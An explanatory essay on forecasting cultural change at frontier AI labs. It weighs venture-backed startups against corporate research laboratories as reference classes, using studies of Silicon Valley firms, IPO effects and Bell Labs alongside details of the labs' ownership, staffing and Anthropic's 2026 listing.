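# Choosing reference classes for forecasting cultural change at frontier AI labs

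## What is being forecast, and what a reference class is

A frontier lab is a company, or a division of one, that trains AI models at or near the highest capability of the day. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind are the best known. One way to forecast how such a lab will behave some years from now is to look at what became of similar organizations, but forecasters disagree about which organizations are similar. Even one observer may give two answers. The engineer Calvin French-Owen published *Reflections on OpenAI* (2025) in July 2025, three weeks after leaving the company. He wrote that OpenAI "started like Los Alamos", the wartime laboratory where the United States designed its first atomic bombs, meaning that it began as a group of scientists and tinkerers at the cutting edge. He also wrote that in many ways it "resembles early Meta", with a blockbuster consumer app, immature infrastructure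 and a wish to move fast.

The two comparisons suggest different futures for OpenAI. After the war, Los Alamos became a permanent weapons laboratory. The federal government funded it, and classification rules limited what its scientists could publish. Meta became a publicly traded advertising company whose founder kept control. Forecasters will watch OpenAI's dealings with the government if they start from Los Alamos, and its user numbers if they start from Meta.

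French-Owen made neither forecast. He compared OpenAI to Los Alamos when describing its origins, and to Meta when describing its engineering, where many of his colleagues had come from Meta. He also warned against treating the company as a monolith, since the longer people had worked there, the more they saw it as a research lab or a nonprofit. Each comparison may therefore be right about a different part of OpenAI, which does little to help a forecaster who needs a single number. He was also only one employee, who worked there for about a year, much of it on one product, and liked the company. Still, such first-hand accounts are rare. Simon Willison (2025), in a note also titled *Reflections on OpenAI*, wrote that he had not seen such detail about OpenAI's internal culture anywhere else.

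### Culture, and how much of it an outsider can see

Edgar Schein, an organizational psychologist at MIT, distinguished three levels of culture in *Organizational Culture and Leadership* (1985). Visible practices, which he called artifacts, are what a newcomer notices in the first week. Stated values are the reasons and ideals members profess. Underlying assumptions are beliefs members have stopped arguing about and may be unable to put into words. Schein thought these assumptions explain the most.

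French-Owen's essay gives examples from each level. One visible practice was OpenAI's reliance on the chat program Slack. He received perhaps ten emails in his whole time there. When he asked about the plan for the next quarter, colleagues told him there was none, though there is one now. The underlying assumption seems to be that a capable person may start something without permission. Three or four prototypes of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, were circulating before the company decided to launch one, and a small team then built the product in seven weeks.

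Culture here means the shared assumptions and habits that determine how members of an organization act when no rule settles the matter. This is close to the deepest of Schein's three levels, which outsiders cannot observe. The other two are easier to see but harder to interpret. For example, French-Owen could not tell people outside OpenAI in any detail what he was working on, which he attributed to the scrutiny the company attracts. Los Alamos was secretive because of a war. The practice looks the same in both places, but different events would end it.

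Another weakness of stated values is that they barely change. OpenAI's *Our structure* gives the company's mission as ensuring that artificial general intelligence benefits all of humanity, and says this mission still guides everything it does. Yet OpenAI has gone from a nonprofit, to a nonprofit with a for-profit subsidiary, to its present corporate form. Judged by its mission statement alone, its culture would seem unchanged since 2015. Anthropic's share prospectus poses a similar problem. The Los Angeles Times column *Anthropic says its goal is to help humanity* (2026) counts 42 uses of "Company Purpose" in the prospectus's 318 pages, and contrasts them with the company's warning that it might not achieve that purpose. The column acknowledges that prospectuses usually mix aspiration and disclaimer in this way. Neither the promise nor the warning shows what an Anthropic engineer would do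 if a worrying test result conflicted with a launch date.

A forecast needs outcomes that an outsider could check. To allow comparison, someone must also be able to look up the same outcomes for a drug company in the 1990s and an AI lab in 2026.

### Four indicators and one question

Four indicators meet that requirement reasonably well.

Changes in what research a lab publishes, and when, are the easiest to follow. A marked change would be starting or stopping publication of a whole kind of work, or a shift of a year or more in the usual delay. French-Owen reported that most of OpenAI's safety work already went unpublished in 2025, and he thought the company should release more of it. Continuing to withhold most of that work would therefore not count as a change, but publishing it regularly would.

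Another indicator is whether safety or quality staff can delay a release. It includes quality staff because drug makers and weapons builders use other names for the safety role. The change to look for is such staff gaining or losing this power. A delay alone is ambiguous evidence. In 2026 Anthropic withheld its model Claude Mythos from the public because of its ability to find and exploit software vulnerabilities, and gave access to a little over 50 organizations instead. Observer (2026) attributed the decision to Anthropic Labs, a unit that develops experimental products. The episode shows that the company will hold back a model, but not whether safety staff could have forced the delay over a product team's objections.

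Staff turnover is easy to count but hard to interpret. A marked change would be the loss of most senior people in research or in safety, or a clear shift in where new staff come from. Google has had a bad year by this measure. *Google AI veterans depart in seismic leadership shift* (The Straits Times, 2026) reports that Jeff Dean, one of its longest-serving AI leaders, left in August 2026 with at least three prominent colleagues, after John Jumper had gone to Anthropic and Noam Shazeer to OpenAI. But people also leave for ordinary reasons. French-Owen guessed that about 70% of leaders' departures from OpenAI happened because growth had changed their jobs.

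The last indicator is whether a lab keeps promises that take money, time or market position to honour. Breaking, withdrawing or narrowing such a promise counts as change, and so does starting to honour one that the lab had ignored. The wording of the promise determines what a forecaster can check later. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) reads the company's prospectus as reaffirming its offer to host embedded evaluators while making any slowing of development depend on the whole industry. On that reading, a forecaster can check in 2031 whether the evaluators are still there, but Anthropic could develop at full speed for five years without breaking its promise on pace.

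The forecast is whether a given lab will change markedly on at least two of these four indicators within five years. Change in either direction counts. For a lab today, the five-year window closes at the end of 2031. For a past organization, the window can open on any date, as long as the forecaster chooses the date before looking at what happened next.

This question is a working choice that does not come from the literature, and other choices would give different answers. Suppose, with invented numbers, that each indicator had a 30% chance of changing markedly in five years and that the four moved independently. The chance of at least one change would be 76%, of at least two 35%, and of at least three 8%. If the four always moved together, all three figures would be 30%. Real organizations presumably fall in between, because safety staff who lose the power to delay a release are also more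 likely to leave. Requiring two of the four is a compromise, because a single change can happen for trivial reasons and a higher threshold would leave very few cases to learn from.

### The labs as of late 2026

French-Owen described a three-horse race between OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, with xAI among those that needed to catch up. xAI, now SpaceXAI, still belongs in the comparison because its ownership has changed the most.

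| Lab | Founded | Owner | Legal form | Staff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 2015 | OpenAI Foundation 26%, Microsoft about 27%, employees and other investors 47% (October 2025) | Public benefit corporation under a nonprofit's control | 4,500 (March 2026) |
| Anthropic | 2021 | Founders, employees, strategic partners and public shareholders | Public benefit corporation with listed shares | About 5,300 (September 2026) |
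| Google DeepMind | 2010 as DeepMind, 2023 in its present form | Alphabet | Division of Google | Alphabet gives only a group total |
| SpaceXAI | 2023, as xAI | SpaceX | Part of a listed company | About 22,000 in all of SpaceX |

A public benefit corporation is a for-profit company whose directors must balance shareholders' interests against a stated public purpose. OpenAI's business took that form in October 2025, in a deal that also lifted long-standing restrictions on raising capital, Fortune (2025) reported. The nonprofit OpenAI Foundation appoints every director of the company and can replace them at any time, so it has far more power than its 26% stake suggests. But at the restructuring, all but one of the Foundation's directors also sat on the company's board, and OpenAI promised only to raise the number who didn't from one to two within a year. If the Foundation wanted to overrule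 the company's board, most of its directors would be overruling themselves. The stakes in the table date from the closing of the deal, and later fundraising will have diluted them. OpenAI's headcount is less certain than Anthropic's because it comes from two unnamed people, who told the Financial Times that the company planned to grow from 4,500 to 8,000 by the end of 2026. Reuters could not verify the report, according to The Indian Express' *OpenAI to nearly double workforce to 8,000 by end-2026*.

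The Business Times' *Anthropic IPO to mint thousands of millionaires* reports, from the filing for Anthropic's stock market listing, that the company had about 5,300 employees on 30 September 2026, up from roughly 940 at the end of 2024. The lower figures still in circulation are older, such as Observer's figure of roughly 2,300 for the end of 2025. This growth matters for the staffing indicator because, even if nobody had left, more than four in five employees in September 2026 would have joined within the previous 21 months. If length of service shapes outlook, as French-Owen thought it did at OpenAI, hiring alone can change Anthropic's culture even if all seven founders stay.

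The founders also have voting control. Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO* explains that, through a company of their own, they hold a single share with 50.1% of the votes on general shareholder matters, while a separate body, the Long-Term Benefit Trust, elects a majority of the board. Mowshowitz points out that the founders and employees together can overrule the Trust. Public shareholders' class of shares carries 49.9% of the votes on general matters, so they can't outvote the founders, but the Los Angeles Times columnist overstates this in writing that they will have no voice at all. If enough of the founders leave, the arrangement lapses, which would change who runs the lab as well as who works there. According to International Business Times' *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns of Uninsurable Catastrophic AI Incident*, if fewer than three founders remain in their company for 90 consecutive days,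 a 450-day transition begins, after which their special share disappears.

Google bought DeepMind, a London company, in 2014 for an estimated $650 million, according to ITPro's *DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis steps aside amid Google leadership shake-up*. In 2023 it merged DeepMind with Google Brain, its own research group in California, though the researchers kept working on separate continents. In August 2026 the co-founder Demis Hassabis handed daily management to Koray Kavukcuoglu, who had already moved to California. The Straits Times' *Google shifts AI power to California in race against Anthropic, OpenAI* describes other leaders of the work on Google's Gemini models gathering there too. The Greek site Insider.gr, relaying the Financial Times in *Google* (2026), described the aim as moving from a culture of scientific research to a business built on AI products. Reports seldom attribute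 such an explicit cultural goal to an owner. Researchers' habits may not follow, but if they do, the change will probably appear first in the publication record.

SpaceX, Elon Musk's rocket company, acquired xAI in February 2026 (Los Angeles Times, *SpaceX combines with xAI at a $1.25-trillion valuation*, 2026). Public records name SpaceX as the "managing member" of X.AI Holdings, the usual term for the owner that runs a limited liability company (BetaNews, *SpaceX absorbs xAI in $1.25T merger ahead of record IPO*, 2026). The lab was renamed SpaceXAI in July (Moon, *xAI is now officially known as SpaceXAI*, 2026). SpaceX's headcount of about 22,000 (Mint, *Anthropic IPO windfall*) includes rocket and satellite staff, so it is a poor guide to the lab's size. By late November, directors were negotiating a merger of SpaceX with the carmaker Tesla (Michael Parekh, in his newsletter *AI*, 2026),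 so the lab's parent may soon change again.

### The inside view and the outside view

A forecaster could try to answer the question from facts like these alone, by reasoning about Anthropic's voting shares or Kavukcuoglu's plans. That would be an inside view, a forecast based on the details of the case and how they affect the outcome. An outside view starts from what happened in a reference class, which is a set of past cases judged similar to this one. The base rate is the share of those cases in which the outcome occurred.

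The psychologist Daniel Kahneman illustrated the difference in *Thinking, Fast and Slow* (2011) with a mistake of his own. In the 1970s he led a team in Israel that was writing a school curriculum on judgment and decision making. After about a year of good progress, he asked everyone to write down how long a finished draft would take. The estimates ranged from one and a half to two and a half years. He then asked Seymour Fox, the team's expert on curricula, how similar teams had fared from the same stage. Fox said that about 40% had never finished and that the rest had needed seven to ten years. He rated Kahneman's team slightly below average, yet minutes earlier his own estimate had been as optimistic as everybody else's. The team carried on and finished eight years later, and the curriculum was never used.

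Fox had the base rate in his head and did not think to use it. Reference class forecasting is a routine for making people use it. Dan Lovallo and Kahneman laid it out in *Delusions of Success* (2003) in five steps:

1. Choose a reference class, broad enough to give meaningful statistics and narrow enough to be comparable.
2. Find out how the outcomes in that class were distributed.
3. Estimate by intuition where the present case will fall.
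4. Judge how well such intuitions have predicted outcomes before, as a correlation *r* between 0 and 1.
5. Move the intuitive estimate towards the class average to match.

With a class average *m* and an intuitive estimate *p*, the corrected forecast is *m* + *r*(*p* − *m*). For the curriculum teams that did finish, *m* is about 8.5 years, the middle of Fox's range, and *p* was 2 years. If *r* were 0.2 (a guess, for illustration), the forecast would be 8.5 − 0.2 × 6.5, or 7.2 years. It would be 8.5 years if intuition were worthless (*r* = 0) and 2 years if it were perfect (*r* = 1). For a yes-or-no question such as the one about the labs, the base rate replaces the average, and the forecaster adjusts it up or down using knowledge of the particular lab.

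Experiments support forecasting from past cases when those cases closely resemble the new one. Roger Buehler, Dale Griffin and Michael Ross reported on Japanese students who expected to finish their essays ten days before the deadline but finished one day before it. When asked about earlier essays, the same students said they usually finished one day before. The economist Robin Hanson has argued that forecasters of distant technological change should likewise look for a class of similar cases instead of picturing how events will unfold. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, replied that last term's essay resembles this term's far more than one great invention resembles another. Without that closeness, he argued, each side just answers the other with its favourite comparison, which he called "reference class tennis". An AI lab clearly resembles a drug company less than one student essay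 resembles the next.

### Why the arithmetic does not choose the class

John Venn observed in *The Logic of Chance* (1866) that any individual thing has an indefinite number of properties and so belongs to an indefinite number of classes. His example was the chance that John Smith, a consumptive Englishman aged fifty, would live to sixty-one. That chance is much lower if we estimate it from figures for consumptives than from figures for Englishmen of fifty, though both sets of figures may be accurate. Philosophers call this the reference class problem.

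In *The Theory of Probability* (1949), Hans Reichenbach proposed using the narrowest class for which reliable statistics exist. This rule works when one class sits inside another, but it fails when two classes overlap and nobody has figures for the overlap, which is usually the case with organizations. Suppose 60 of 100 venture-backed startups changed markedly, as did 20 of 100 corporate research laboratories, and five organizations are on both lists. All five may have changed, or none, so the rates of 60% and 20% don't determine the rate for organizations in both classes. Narrowing the class further soon leaves no known outcomes to count. For example, Anthropic is the only public benefit corporation that trains frontier models and whose founders hold a majority of the votes, and its outcome is what the forecaster wants to know.

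Alan Hájek's *The Reference Class Problem Is Your Problem Too* (2007) argues that the problem affects the other main accounts of probability as well as those that define it as a frequency. The only exceptions are accounts so permissive that they give no guidance on what to believe. Hájek suggested treating conditional probabilities as basic. The chance that a lab changes given that it is venture-backed can then have a definite value, and so can the chance that it changes given that it is part of a large corporation, but there need be no unconditional chance that it changes. This resolves the logical problem but leaves the forecaster with several correct numbers and no instruction about which to use.

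The labs fit several descriptions at once. OpenAI began as a research nonprofit, has raised money on a scale few startups have, and counts Microsoft among its largest owners. SpaceXAI is an AI company inside a rocket company that holds tens of billions of dollars in federal agreements, so "startup" and "defense contractor" both describe it. Choosing any one of these descriptions as the reference class implies a claim about causes, for instance that whoever pays for an organization shapes its habits more than the kind of work it does. Evidence about how organizations have changed can support or weaken such a claim.

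## The case for venture-backed startups

The case for startups rests on the claim that an organization's funding shapes its habits. OpenAI and Anthropic grew on capital from outside investors who hoped to sell their shares for far more than they paid. Employees share that hope because both companies pay them partly in stock. Both have hired faster than newcomers can absorb the old ways of working, and both have rivals who will ship a product if they don't. Many young technology companies have lived under these pressures, which is part of the appeal of French-Owen's comparison with early Meta. Researchers have also recorded what happened to hundreds of these companies, whereas there are only a handful of frontier labs to study.

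Some people who follow the industry would stop calling frontier AI companies "labs". They point out that laboratories don't sell software to hundreds of millions of users, hire many lobbyists or compete for tens of billions of dollars of investment. Facebook, Amazon, Apple and Netflix also employ many researchers, but they aren't usually called labs. They think the word is still used because of marketing and historical accident, and that it makes profit-seeking companies sound harmless.

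People who make this argument also accept that these companies contain real labs. That is a large concession, because publication habits and the powers of safety staff are mostly features of those labs. Their examples are also mature corporations, so the argument supports "technology company" as a reference class better than "startup", which needs evidence about young firms.

### Five ways to found a company

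The most detailed evidence comes from the Stanford Project on Emerging Companies, which studied young technology firms in Silicon Valley. *Labor Pains* (Baron, Hannan and Burton 2001) describes a sample of 173 firms in computing, telecommunications, semiconductors, and medical and biological technology. Each had at least ten employees, and the typical firm was six years old when the researchers first visited in 1994 or 1995. They asked a founder whether he or she had started with a blueprint for the organization in mind, and they asked the current chief executive a parallel question about the present.

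Two researchers then coded the answers on three dimensions. Attachment is what keeps employees at the firm, which may be a sense of belonging (the researchers called it love), interesting work, or money. Selection is what the firm looks for in a recruit, which may be skills for an immediate task, long-term potential, or fit with the culture. Coordination and control may come from peers, professional norms, formal procedures, or direct supervision by a boss. These options allow 36 combinations, but the answers clustered in five. The counts below come from *Organizational identities and the hazard of change* (Hannan, Baron and colleagues, 2006), which had both interviews for 156 of the project's firms.

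| Founder's model | What keeps staff | Basis of selection | Control | Firms at founding | Of these, same category at interview |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Engineering | Interesting work | Skills | Peers and culture | 49 | 25 |
| Star | Interesting work | Potential | Professional norms | 13 | 6 |
| Commitment | Belonging | Fit | Peers and culture | 11 | 7 |
| Bureaucracy | Interesting work | Skills | Formal procedures | 8 | 5 |
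| Autocracy | Money | Skills | Direct oversight | 5 | 3 |
| None of the five | Varies | Varies | Varies | 70 | 48 |

Hannan and colleagues counted 49% of the firms as having changed their blueprint. The table shows somewhat fewer changes, presumably because it doesn't count a switch from one unclassified mixture to another. Firms that moved to one of the five models most often moved to bureaucracy, which grew from 8 firms to 26. Hannan told Stanford GSB (2007) that bureaucratic and autocratic models work better as a company grows, but that moving to them from a star or commitment model is dangerous. Some firms had made such a switch under pressure from investors, particularly when money was short.

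In the smaller group of firms that also supplied staffing data, 57% of those still run by a founder had kept the original blueprint on every dimension, compared with 23% of those where someone else had taken over. OpenAI and Anthropic both still have a founder as chief executive, so the average for all startups probably overstates how readily these two labs will change.

### What happened to firms that changed

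Baron and colleagues had yearly turnover figures for 101 firms, which lost 13% of their staff in an average year. Firms that had changed their blueprint lost more. The researchers modelled the square root of turnover, and each changed dimension of the blueprint added 0.66 to that root. They report that changing all three dimensions adds 3.9 percentage points to turnover, but they got this figure by squaring the difference between two square roots. Squaring each predicted root first gives turnover of about 7% a year for an unchanged firm and 21% for a completely changed one, a gap of 14 points.

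At those rates, an unchanged firm would still have about 71% of its present staff after five years, and a completely changed firm about 31%. If senior researchers left at the same rate as other staff, the completely changed firm would show a marked change on the staffing indicator. They may leave faster, because firms that had changed their blueprint had unusually many recent hires and unusually few people with five or more years' service, even after adjusting for recent turnover. The study describes this result as exploratory, but it suggests that long-serving staff leave first.

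They also couldn't date the changes, so departures may have prompted some firms to adopt a new blueprint. Two findings make this less likely. Replacing the chief executive was associated with higher turnover mainly when the blueprint also changed, and no interviewee described changing the culture to stop people leaving.

In the follow-up study, Hannan and colleagues took the blueprints recorded at the interviews and tracked the firms until June 2001, so the blueprint changes came before the failures. They counted a firm as failed if it disbanded, vanished, or sold itself in evident distress. In a given month, a firm still in business was about three times as likely to fail if it had changed its blueprint. Hiring an outsider as chief executive without changing the blueprint made no appreciable difference. Only 28 of the 154 firms in this analysis failed, so the threefold figure is rough. No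 firm with a commitment founder failed, but there were at most eleven such firms.

### Imprinting

The project's explanation for these results is imprinting, the lasting effect of an organization's founding conditions. The idea goes back to the sociologist Arthur Stinchcombe in the 1960s. Founders recruit people who fit their idea of the company. Those people form expectations about what they and the firm owe each other, and later procedures develop around those expectations. A new blueprint then breaks an understanding that early employees thought they had with the firm.

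The founder's recollected blueprint predicted how much administration a firm had at the time of the interview, while the current chief executive's blueprint did not. If executives had merely been describing the company around them, the current chief executive's blueprint should have been the better predictor. *The Road Taken* (Baron, Burton and Hannan, 1996) traced a similar influence of founders' models on how firms later managed their personnel.

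It is less clear which imprints last. *Inertia and Change in the Early Years*, an early paper from the project, covering 100 firms, reported that star and commitment models were less stable than engineering ones. In the larger 2001 sample, commitment was among the most persistent. With so few firms in a category, a few interviews can reverse the ranking.

The categories are still useful for thinking about the labs. Weinberg reports in *Anthropic's IPO turns tech researchers into overnight millionaires* that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, told prospective investors the company had been "very disciplined" about rejecting technically talented people who didn't fit its culture. Companies that follow the commitment model also select for fit. OpenAI, with the self-started projects that French-Owen described, sounds closer to the engineering model. If so, the Stanford record suggests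 that OpenAI could move to bureaucracy with little disruption, while a similar move at Anthropic would be rarer and more disruptive. Neither lab fits neatly, though. Anthropic offers belonging, interesting work and a great deal of money all at once, and the Stanford scheme has no separate category for people who stay because they believe in a public mission.

### What a stock market listing does

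Many startups aim for an initial public offering (IPO), the first sale of shares to the general public. *Does Going Public Affect Innovation?* (Bernstein, 2015) compares firms that completed an IPO with firms that filed for one and withdrew. Comparing public firms with private ones would not isolate the effect of the IPO, because firms often go public just after a breakthrough, and their next inventions might look ordinary by comparison even if they had stayed private.

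This comparison can still mislead, because a firm may withdraw when its research is going badly. Bernstein therefore used movements in the NASDAQ, an index of mostly technology shares, during the weeks when bankers sound out investors. If the index falls in those weeks, a firm is more likely to withdraw, but the fall should have little direct effect on the quality of its inventions years later. Economists call such a variable an instrument. Because whether a firm lists then depends partly on luck, we can use later differences between listed and private firms to study the effect of listing itself. The method fails if market swings affect later research in some other way, such as by reducing private funding. Comparing firms that filed in the same year reduces this risk but doesn't remove it.

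Andrews (2013), writing for Stanford before the study was published, reports its main figures. The study covered 40,000 patents and nearly 2,000 companies that planned listings between 1985 and 2003. The quality of patents, judged by how often later patents cited them, fell by about 40% in the five years after a listing. (Bernstein's 2011 draft put the decline at 50%.) Inventors were about 18% more likely to leave firms that listed, and the quality of patents by those who stayed fell by 48%. The firms also hired new inventors and bought more technology from outside.

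Another research team reached a compatible result with a different measure. *Want your company to remain innovative?* (2015) reports that newly public firms brought out more innovations than before, but that these were more conservative.

The 18% is a relative increase. If 20% of a private firm's inventors would leave within five years, for example, going public would raise that to about 24%, which is far less than the loss of most senior researchers. Going public has a larger effect on the kind of work people do, and Bernstein thinks this change also drives the departures. In Business Insider's *Why Growing Companies Often See Their Most Innovative Employees Bolt*, he said that inventors leave when a company changes which projects it chooses and its aims no longer match theirs. Patents are weak evidence of whether a firm publishes its research, so the link to the publication indicator is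 only suggestive.

The effects were also weaker in firms whose chief executive chaired the board and so had more protection from investors. Anthropic's founders are protected in a different way, by holding a majority of the votes on general matters. By analogy, a forecast based on the average newly listed firm would probably overestimate the stock market's influence on Anthropic.

### Anthropic's listing

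Anthropic began trading on the NASDAQ on 19 November 2026. It sold shares at $83 each, raising about $81 billion at a valuation of roughly $1.5 trillion, as Mint's *Anthropic’s $81 billion IPO creates a massive payday* reports. The shares closed the first day at $97.17.

Employees' combined stake was worth around $232 billion at the offer price, an average of $44 million each, according to International Business Times' *Anthropic IPO Makes Most of Its Workers Millionaires*. Individual stakes vary widely. Weinberg reports a New York Times analysis in which someone who received options on $1 million of stock in 2024 would have about $66 million once the options vest, meaning the person has worked long enough to own them outright. Hill, a marketplace for private shares, estimates that 96% of staff hold more than $1 million. The research firm Sacra estimates that only about 2,800 current and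 former employees do, but it counts only vested shares and assumes a slightly lower valuation. Both estimates come from models because the company's filing doesn't disclose individual employees' holdings.

Most companies bar employees from selling shares for three to six months after a listing. According to The Business Times, Anthropic let everyone except the founders sell up to 10% of their holdings on the first day, and will let them sell up to another 35% after it reports its 2026 results. After that, most employees must fix the number, price and date of any sale in advance, and many will have to wait 60 days before selling. Tiền Phong reports that the number who sold on the first day is not yet known.

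These dates matter because stock may have kept people from leaving. Antena 3 reports that Hill's chief executive, Andrew Benson, told CNN that Anthropic's departure rate had been very low because staff knew how much leaving would cost them. That cost is falling, since by the end of September employees could already exercise options carrying about $73 billion of the $119 billion in paper gains. One founder in the Stanford study worried about the point when staff can sell their stock. His employees had "worked very hard for six years" to reach their IPO, and he was looking for a new goal to motivate them afterward.

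An exodus is far from certain, though. In the Stanford data, turnover fell the longer a firm had been public, possibly because employees were waiting for options to vest. Anthropic also offered in 2025 to buy up to 20% of the shares of anyone with at least two years' service, capped at $2 million per person, according to The Decoder's *Some Anthropic staffers are poised to become millionaires this month*. Benson's remark about low departures came after that buyback. But $2 million is small compared with the fortunes some employees now have, so this is only weak evidence about what they will do next.

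Amodei has reportedly worried that large financial incentives could make it harder to keep employees committed to the company's mission. The Free Press Journal attributes this to Axios, via Fortune. According to the same reports, Anthropic asks job candidates how they would feel if it gave up its AI ambitions for safety reasons and its stock fell to zero. In the Stanford terms, the question tests whether money is a candidate's main attachment. It probably screens out some candidates who admit that it is. But it can't show what a sincere recruit will want after becoming rich, and a candidate who needs the job can guess the right answer. One anonymous candidate wrote online that they would not be happy with that outcome, though nobody has verified the account.

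### Smaller, poorer and still alive

The Stanford firms were far smaller than Anthropic. The median firm in the turnover study had about 40 employees, few enough for a founder to know them all and hire most of them personally. The largest had about 1,660, less than a third of Anthropic's headcount. Firms that had not yet gone public averaged about $12 million in annual revenue, so a bad quarter could threaten their survival and force changes that a lab with billions in the bank could postpone. The firms also weren't all venture-backed. Venture capital was present in only 54% of the monthly observations of firms that were still private.

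Both studies also began with firms that had already done well. A firm needed ten employees to enter the Stanford sample and a serious prospect of going public to enter Bernstein's. MIT Sloan Management Review's *Commitment Counts* cites an estimate that six of every million ideas for a high-tech business become public companies. If changing the blueprint makes failure more likely, some of the firms that changed had closed before the interviewers arrived, and the rate of change among all startups is higher than 49%. The rate among survivors may still be the better guide for labs as rich as OpenAI and Anthropic. Choosing Meta or Google as the model startup is harder to defend, because people remember those companies for their success.

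The class fits Google DeepMind and SpaceXAI worst, since both sit inside established companies. Their loss of independence is typical of startups, though. Hannan and colleagues counted 70 acquisitions and 12 mergers among their firms, against 18 that disbanded or disappeared. But they stopped following a company once it lost its independence, so their study lacks data on the stage these two labs are in.

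Two of the four indicators are missing. Neither study recorded whether quality or safety staff could hold back a product or whether firms kept promises that cost them money.

### A forecast from startups alone

In the Stanford data, 49% of firms changed their blueprint in about six years. At a constant rate, about 43% would change in five. For firms with a founder still in charge, the same calculation gives 37%, which seems the better starting point for OpenAI and Anthropic.

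Very fast hiring should raise the figure, as should Anthropic's listing in its case. Imprinting should lower it, since both labs are past their earliest years, when a blueprint is presumably easiest to change. The figure should also be lower because a lab could adopt a new blueprint without changing markedly on two of the four indicators, but higher because it could change on two of them while keeping its blueprint. A reasonable estimate from this class alone is about 45% for either lab by the end of 2031, and anything between 30% and 60% would be defensible. The class doesn't support an estimate for Google DeepMind or SpaceXAI.

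The most likely changes are that early staff will leave and research will become safer and more incremental. At Anthropic, the first real test of the staffing forecast comes in 2027, after the 35% selling window opens. Startups also tend to adopt formal procedures as they grow. We can't tell from the startup record whether a frontier lab would be more likely to adopt procedures that require safety staff to sign off on each release or ones that let a product team overrule them, though it might adopt either.

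## The case for corporate research laboratories

The startup record offers little guidance on AI labs inside large companies, such as Google DeepMind and Meta's AI research group. The obvious alternative is the corporate research laboratory, where a company pays scientists to do open-ended research and hopes to earn money from it eventually. The scientists want to choose their own problems and publish the results, but the company wants products and controls the budget. When competition reduces profits, the company would probably use that control to move the laboratory away from publication and free choice of problems, towards product work and secrecy.

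This class has a practical advantage over startups because researchers have counted the scientific papers that thousands of companies published over a quarter of a century. Those counts come close to measuring the publication indicator directly.

### Bell Labs

The best-known example is Bell Laboratories, founded in 1925 as the research arm of the Bell System, the regulated monopoly that ran most of the American telephone network. Most of Bell's operating companies funded the laboratories through a levy on their service revenue, which state regulators approved. The National Research Council's *Renewing U.S. Telecommunications Research* (2006) credits this stable income with almost six decades of unrestricted research. The results included the transistor, the laser and six Nobel prizes. A former insider told *Physics Today* that AT&T, the parent company, still kept track of the work during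 this period.

The monopoly also let Bell share its research at little risk, since it had few competitors who could exploit what it revealed. Some of this openness was compulsory. A 1956 antitrust settlement forced Bell to license all its existing patents free of charge, as Watzinger, Fackler and colleagues describe in *How Antitrust Enforcement Can Spur Innovation*. As the breakup of the monopoly approached, the trade magazine Communications News ran the headline *Bell Labs Won't Have to Share Ideas as Much* (1983).

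The breakup took effect in 1984. The local telephone companies became independent, stopped supporting Bell Labs and set up their own research consortium. AT&T kept most of Bell Labs and still funded it from a charge on revenue, but it now had to compete with MCI and Sprint for long-distance calls. It pledged to continue basic and applied research. Meanwhile the research director, Arno Penzias, pushed projects closer to the telephone business, and critics noticed a slow decline in fundamental work, according to the Museum of Broadcast Communications' *Bell Telephone Laboratories*.

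In 1996 AT&T spun off its equipment business as Lucent Technologies, which took the Bell Labs name and most of its staff. About a quarter of the researchers stayed with AT&T. The American Institute of Physics' *Bell Labs Innovations* records that Lucent moved most development departments into its business divisions and left research in Bell Labs. Lucent's chairman put his headquarters inside the laboratory. Staff welcomed the new owner at first, and told MIT Technology Review it was the best thing to have happened to them in years.

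Headcounts suggest that they had some reason for optimism. The National Research Council cites Michael Noll's figures for the Bell System and all the companies descended from it, which together had about 1,200 researchers in 1981, 1,920 in 1997 and 1,570 in 2001. Thirteen years after the breakup, the Bell companies employed more researchers than before it. The council was arguing for more research funding and so had good reason to stress decline, which makes the increase more credible. But headcounts don't show what the researchers were working on.

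Lucent gave Bell Labs roughly 1% of its revenue, so the laboratory's budget fell when Lucent shrank. The French company Alcatel acquired Lucent in December 2006. Soon afterwards Bell Labs disbanded its materials science research, and former staff told Physics Today that basic physics there was dead. One of them, Dick Slusher, said that for the first 30 of his 41 years at Bell the criterion was "Do good physics". Then researchers were expected to help the company, and finally to find work that outsiders would pay for. This is a change in culture as defined here, because scientists changed their assumptions about what they were there to do. The change took more than 20 years from the breakup of AT&T.

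Bell needed its researchers' vacuum tube amplifier to carry calls across the continent, but Xerox could keep selling copiers whatever its Palo Alto Research Center (PARC) discovered. PARC invented the graphical user interface, the windows and icons through which most people now use a computer, but Apple and Microsoft made most of the money from it. PARC is an example of how a company can fail to profit from research outside its main business. It is weaker evidence about culture, because a laboratory can lose the profits from an invention without its scientists changing how they work. It does suggest that research outside the main business is the most vulnerable when money runs short.

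### Thousands of companies, 1980 to 2006

Bell Labs and PARC are famous, so they may be unusual. Arora, Belenzon and Patacconi, in *The decline of science in corporate R&D*, examined more than 4,000 publicly traded American companies that did research and held at least one patent. They matched the companies to 452,297 scientific articles with at least one author employed by a company, and used patents to measure more applied work. Between 1980 and 2006, the average number of papers per publishing firm fell by about 60%, while the average number of patents roughly doubled.

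Part of the fall came from new companies that published little, so the researchers also compared companies with their own past to isolate changes within each company.

| Firms | Comparison | Fall in papers per year, per decade |
|---|---|---|
| All | With others in the same industry | 20% |
| Those that ever published | With others in the same industry | Close to 40% |
| Those that ever published | With their own past | About 20% |
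| Those already publishing in 1980–85 | With their own past | About 25% |

The last row is the most relevant to an established laboratory. These firms published about 19 papers a year at the start and about 14 a decade later. The decline was concentrated in the most prestigious journals, while output in the least prestigious barely changed. Drug companies were a partial exception because they published more papers overall, though fewer in leading journals.

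Companies might publish less because research has become less valuable, because it costs more, or because they have become more secretive. Arora and colleagues used prices to choose between these explanations. If research had merely become more expensive, a company's existing expertise should have gained value, because it would be harder to replace. If companies had merely become more secretive, their expertise should have kept its value, and buyers should still have paid for it. Instead, among firms with established research programs, the stock market value associated with one paper fell from about $900,000 in the first decade to $295,000 by the end of the second. Acquirers also stopped paying extra for a record of publication, though they still paid for patents.

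They concluded that research had become less valuable to the companies doing it, although they couldn't rule out other explanations. Inventions still drew on science as much as before, but companies could increasingly get that science from universities and startups. Other possible reasons include pressure for quick profits, tougher competition and narrower businesses with fewer uses for unexpected discoveries. *Killing the Golden Goose?* (2015), an earlier version of the paper, linked the decline to globalization and narrower businesses. The later version discusses such causes but doesn't test them.

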